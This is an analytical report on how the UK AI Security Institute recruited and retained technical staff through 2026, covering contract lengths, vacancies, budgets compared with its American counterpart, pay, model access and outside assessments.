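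AISI's contract lengths allow a rough estimate of how many people it has to replace. If it had 100 technical staff on 24-month contracts and all of them left at the end, it would need 50 new people a year to stay the same size. If half stayed for a second contract, the average stay would be three years and it would need about 33 a year. The Civil Service Commission lists 15 AISI appointments for six months of 2025, equivalent to 30 a year, though the list covers only better-paid people hired by exception. Hiring by exception alone would roughly sustain a team of 100 if half its members renewed.

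The increase of about 77 technical staff since February 2024 is net of departures, so AISI must have hired more than 77. Many of the first researchers were probably on contracts or secondments of two years or less, most of which would have ended by early 2026 unless AISI extended them.

A two-year "tour of duty" makes the job acceptable to people who would never commit to a career in the civil service. AISI also benefits when these researchers go back to industry, since a lab's safety team is easier to work with if some of its members know how the institute tests models. But AISI has to keep recruiting, vetting and training replacements, and a researcher who needs six months to become fully useful has only 18 months left on a two-year contract.

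AISI can reduce what it loses when staff leave by building their knowledge into tools. Inspect, its open-source software for testing models, is the clearest example. The Talent & Operations team has also built an internal chatbot that answers questions using the institute's knowledge base. Neither would replace an experienced red-teamer, whose skill is partly knowing which attack to try next.

AISI may also want some people to leave. The March 2026 advert describes a performance process that requires feedback from colleagues and uses panels to compare ratings across teams. A high turnover rate would be less worrying if AISI had chosen not to renew many of the leavers' contracts, so a useful figure would count those leavers separately from people AISI wanted to keep.

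Most of what is known about where staff go when they leave concerns senior people. Those whose next jobs are public mostly went to universities, other parts of government or, in Irving's case, a new non-profit, and none is known to have gone straight to a frontier lab. Their moves are a poor guide to where engineers go, because engineers are generally younger and have more to gain from a lab salary. The 15 people named on the Commission's 2025 list would be a better group to follow. Once their contracts end, a journalist could fairly easily find out how many had joined a company whose models they used to test.

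### Hiring as a bottleneck in 2026

In the March 2026 advert, AISI described its Talent team's job as recruiting people "who would not normally be available to government". The team looks for candidates itself instead of waiting for applications, and has a presence at conferences and in the AI safety community. DSIT's permanent secretary wrote in the 2026 accounts that a new AI sourcing function was bringing leading AI specialists into the department. Departments do not usually set up such teams if adverts alone attract enough good applicants.

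In its risk register, DSIT raised its estimate of the likelihood that it would fail to build the skills it needed, especially digital skills, from "possible" to "likely" during 2025–26, and lowered the expected impact from high to medium. It also reported that it had continued to attract recruits with the right skills. These assessments cover the whole department, including the large teams that run government websites, so they are weak evidence about the Institute's hundred or so AI specialists.

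The adverts themselves are more informative, and AISI had surprisingly few. In June 2026 there were six open roles, according to 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute*, a page on the careers charity's job board, which may not have listed them all. In October the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its own board, but four of them only invited expressions of interest. The other four were for specific jobs:

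- an engineering lead for the team that studies how AI influences people
- a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks
- a leader for work on the risks of AI agents
- a research engineer or scientist for the alignment red team

On 23 November the AI Security Institute's careers page showed a message that there were no open technical roles, but this may be the default text when the listings fail to load. The only vacancy listed was for an engineer to look after workplace technology.

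Four vacancies in a team of more than 100 suggest that by the autumn AISI was not short of people in general. An institute that could not find suitable people would normally have many adverts open for a long time. AISI may have filled the posts it had money for, or slowed hiring while the government moved it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. It can also use expressions of interest to collect names and then appoint by exception without advertising a job, so it wanted at least as many people as it advertised for.

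AISI seems to be short of senior people. Three of the four specific jobs it advertised in October had "lead" or "senior" in the title, and one of the expressions of interest was for a Research Director. It had also spent the summer looking for a Chief Research Officer on a salary of £230,000 or more. Its salaries are furthest below the labs' at this level, and there are few candidates anywhere.

AISI also leaves some vacancies open by choice. The person in charge of recruitment is supposed to be "comfortable not making a hire rather than making a mediocre one". This is sensible for research leaders, because a weak one can waste a whole team's time.

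### Why the team grew

AISI expanded because ministers from both main parties chose to fund it, and that funding determined the number of posts. The Taskforce started with £100 million in 2023, and by 2026 The New York Times put the government's backing at £360 million. But in the same years, according to the Institute for Government (2026), the government was setting ambitious savings targets for administrative budgets and using exit schemes to encourage civil servants to leave.

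AISI's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a similar mission and recruits in the country where most frontier labs are based. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. But AISI had around ten times its budget, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The New York Times reported that the American centre would receive about $10 million in 2026. If AISI's £360 million covers five years, it comes to about $96 million a year, also roughly ten times as much.

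Ten million dollars would pay 51 people at AISI's highest technical salary, with nothing left for pensions, offices or computing. Even with a good mission and early access to models, an institute could not have built a technical team of 100 on that budget. The comparison does not show how much AISI's hiring rules mattered, because the two institutes differ in both funding and hiring rules.

Pay was probably the next most important factor. AISI could hardly have hired many experienced engineers on base salary alone, which was at most £68,770 for technical staff in 2025. But it has offered almost the same total pay since November 2023, so pay cannot explain why the team grew faster in some periods than in others.

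The case that AISI's agreement with the Civil Service Commission sped up hiring is weaker. AISI added at least two researchers a month in spring 2024, probably before the agreement had much effect, and just under three a month on average afterwards. A larger budget or a bigger recruitment team could account for this modest increase. The agreement may have mattered more for recruiting particular people with a lab offer and a deadline than for the total number of researchers.

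Mission and access are hard to separate, since testing unreleased models is much of what makes the work feel important. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, described his colleagues as people from around the world who had "answered the call". Directors are expected to write such things in year-end messages, so the lab pay that some staff gave up is better evidence of their commitment. AISI also offered access that was hard to find elsewhere. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

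That advantage looked less secure by the autumn. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI waited 17 days for its access to be restored after the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. The gap was too short to affect recruitment figures, but someone deciding that October whether to leave a lab would have had reason to ask how much of the promised access they could count on.

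Being in London also helped AISI recruit. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and Oxford and Cambridge are close by. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also mention the organisations that have grown up around AISI, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. London has fewer frontier labs than San Francisco, so AISI faces less competition for researchers who want to stay in the city. This fits with the concentration of AISI's jobs in London. But the local job market does not explain recruits such as Xander Davies, an American who chose AISI over a job in San Francisco.

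In January 2025, when Donald Trump's election had made the future of the American institute uncertain, TIME suggested that AISI might also attract researchers simply because it was stable. That was fair at the time, but AISI has since had three directors, a new name and a new parent department, and the UK has a new prime minister. AISI can no longer offer much more stability than its rivals.

### Judgments from outside

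MPs gave their clearest judgment on AISI's staffing in May 2024, when the Commons science committee praised the team. Research Professional News reported that the committee's "major concern" was that AISI could not get access to developers' future models, so the committee thought recruitment was going better than negotiations with the companies. No select committee appears to have judged AISI's staffing as directly in 2026. In March that year, a peer asked in a written question what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources, according to Parallel Parliament.

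TIME reported that AISI had won the industry's respect and had "poached big-name researchers" from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But at the start of 2025, it reported, AISI lacked the expertise, equipment and access to study the weights of frontier models, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. Irving told TIME that AISI would ask the companies for weights again if it built a team able to use them. Early recruitment had produced a team that was good at testing models from the outside, but headcount figures would not have shown these gaps.

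In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri judged that AISI had brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Their source is a January 2026 article by the Civil Service Commission about its own scheme, so their judgment may well be right, but it does not independently confirm the Commission's account. They call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them, for instance by turning the institute into a funder of research. AISI already funds research through the Alignment Project, which had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams by June 2026, so its researchers presumably spend some of their time choosing and supervising other people's work.

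Others want the government to grow faster. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, an interviewee with links to AISI who was speaking personally, argued that the gap between what AI can do and what governments can oversee is still widening. On this view, AISI could fall behind even if it met all its hiring targets.

The number of models tested is a rough measure of what the extra staff achieved. TIME counted 16 by January 2025, and DSIT reported more than 30 by July 2026, so AISI tested at roughly the same rate as before with a much larger team. But newer models can carry out long tasks, such as a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which take far more work to evaluate than a set of questions. AISI has also moved many of its people into research on alignment, control and societal resilience.
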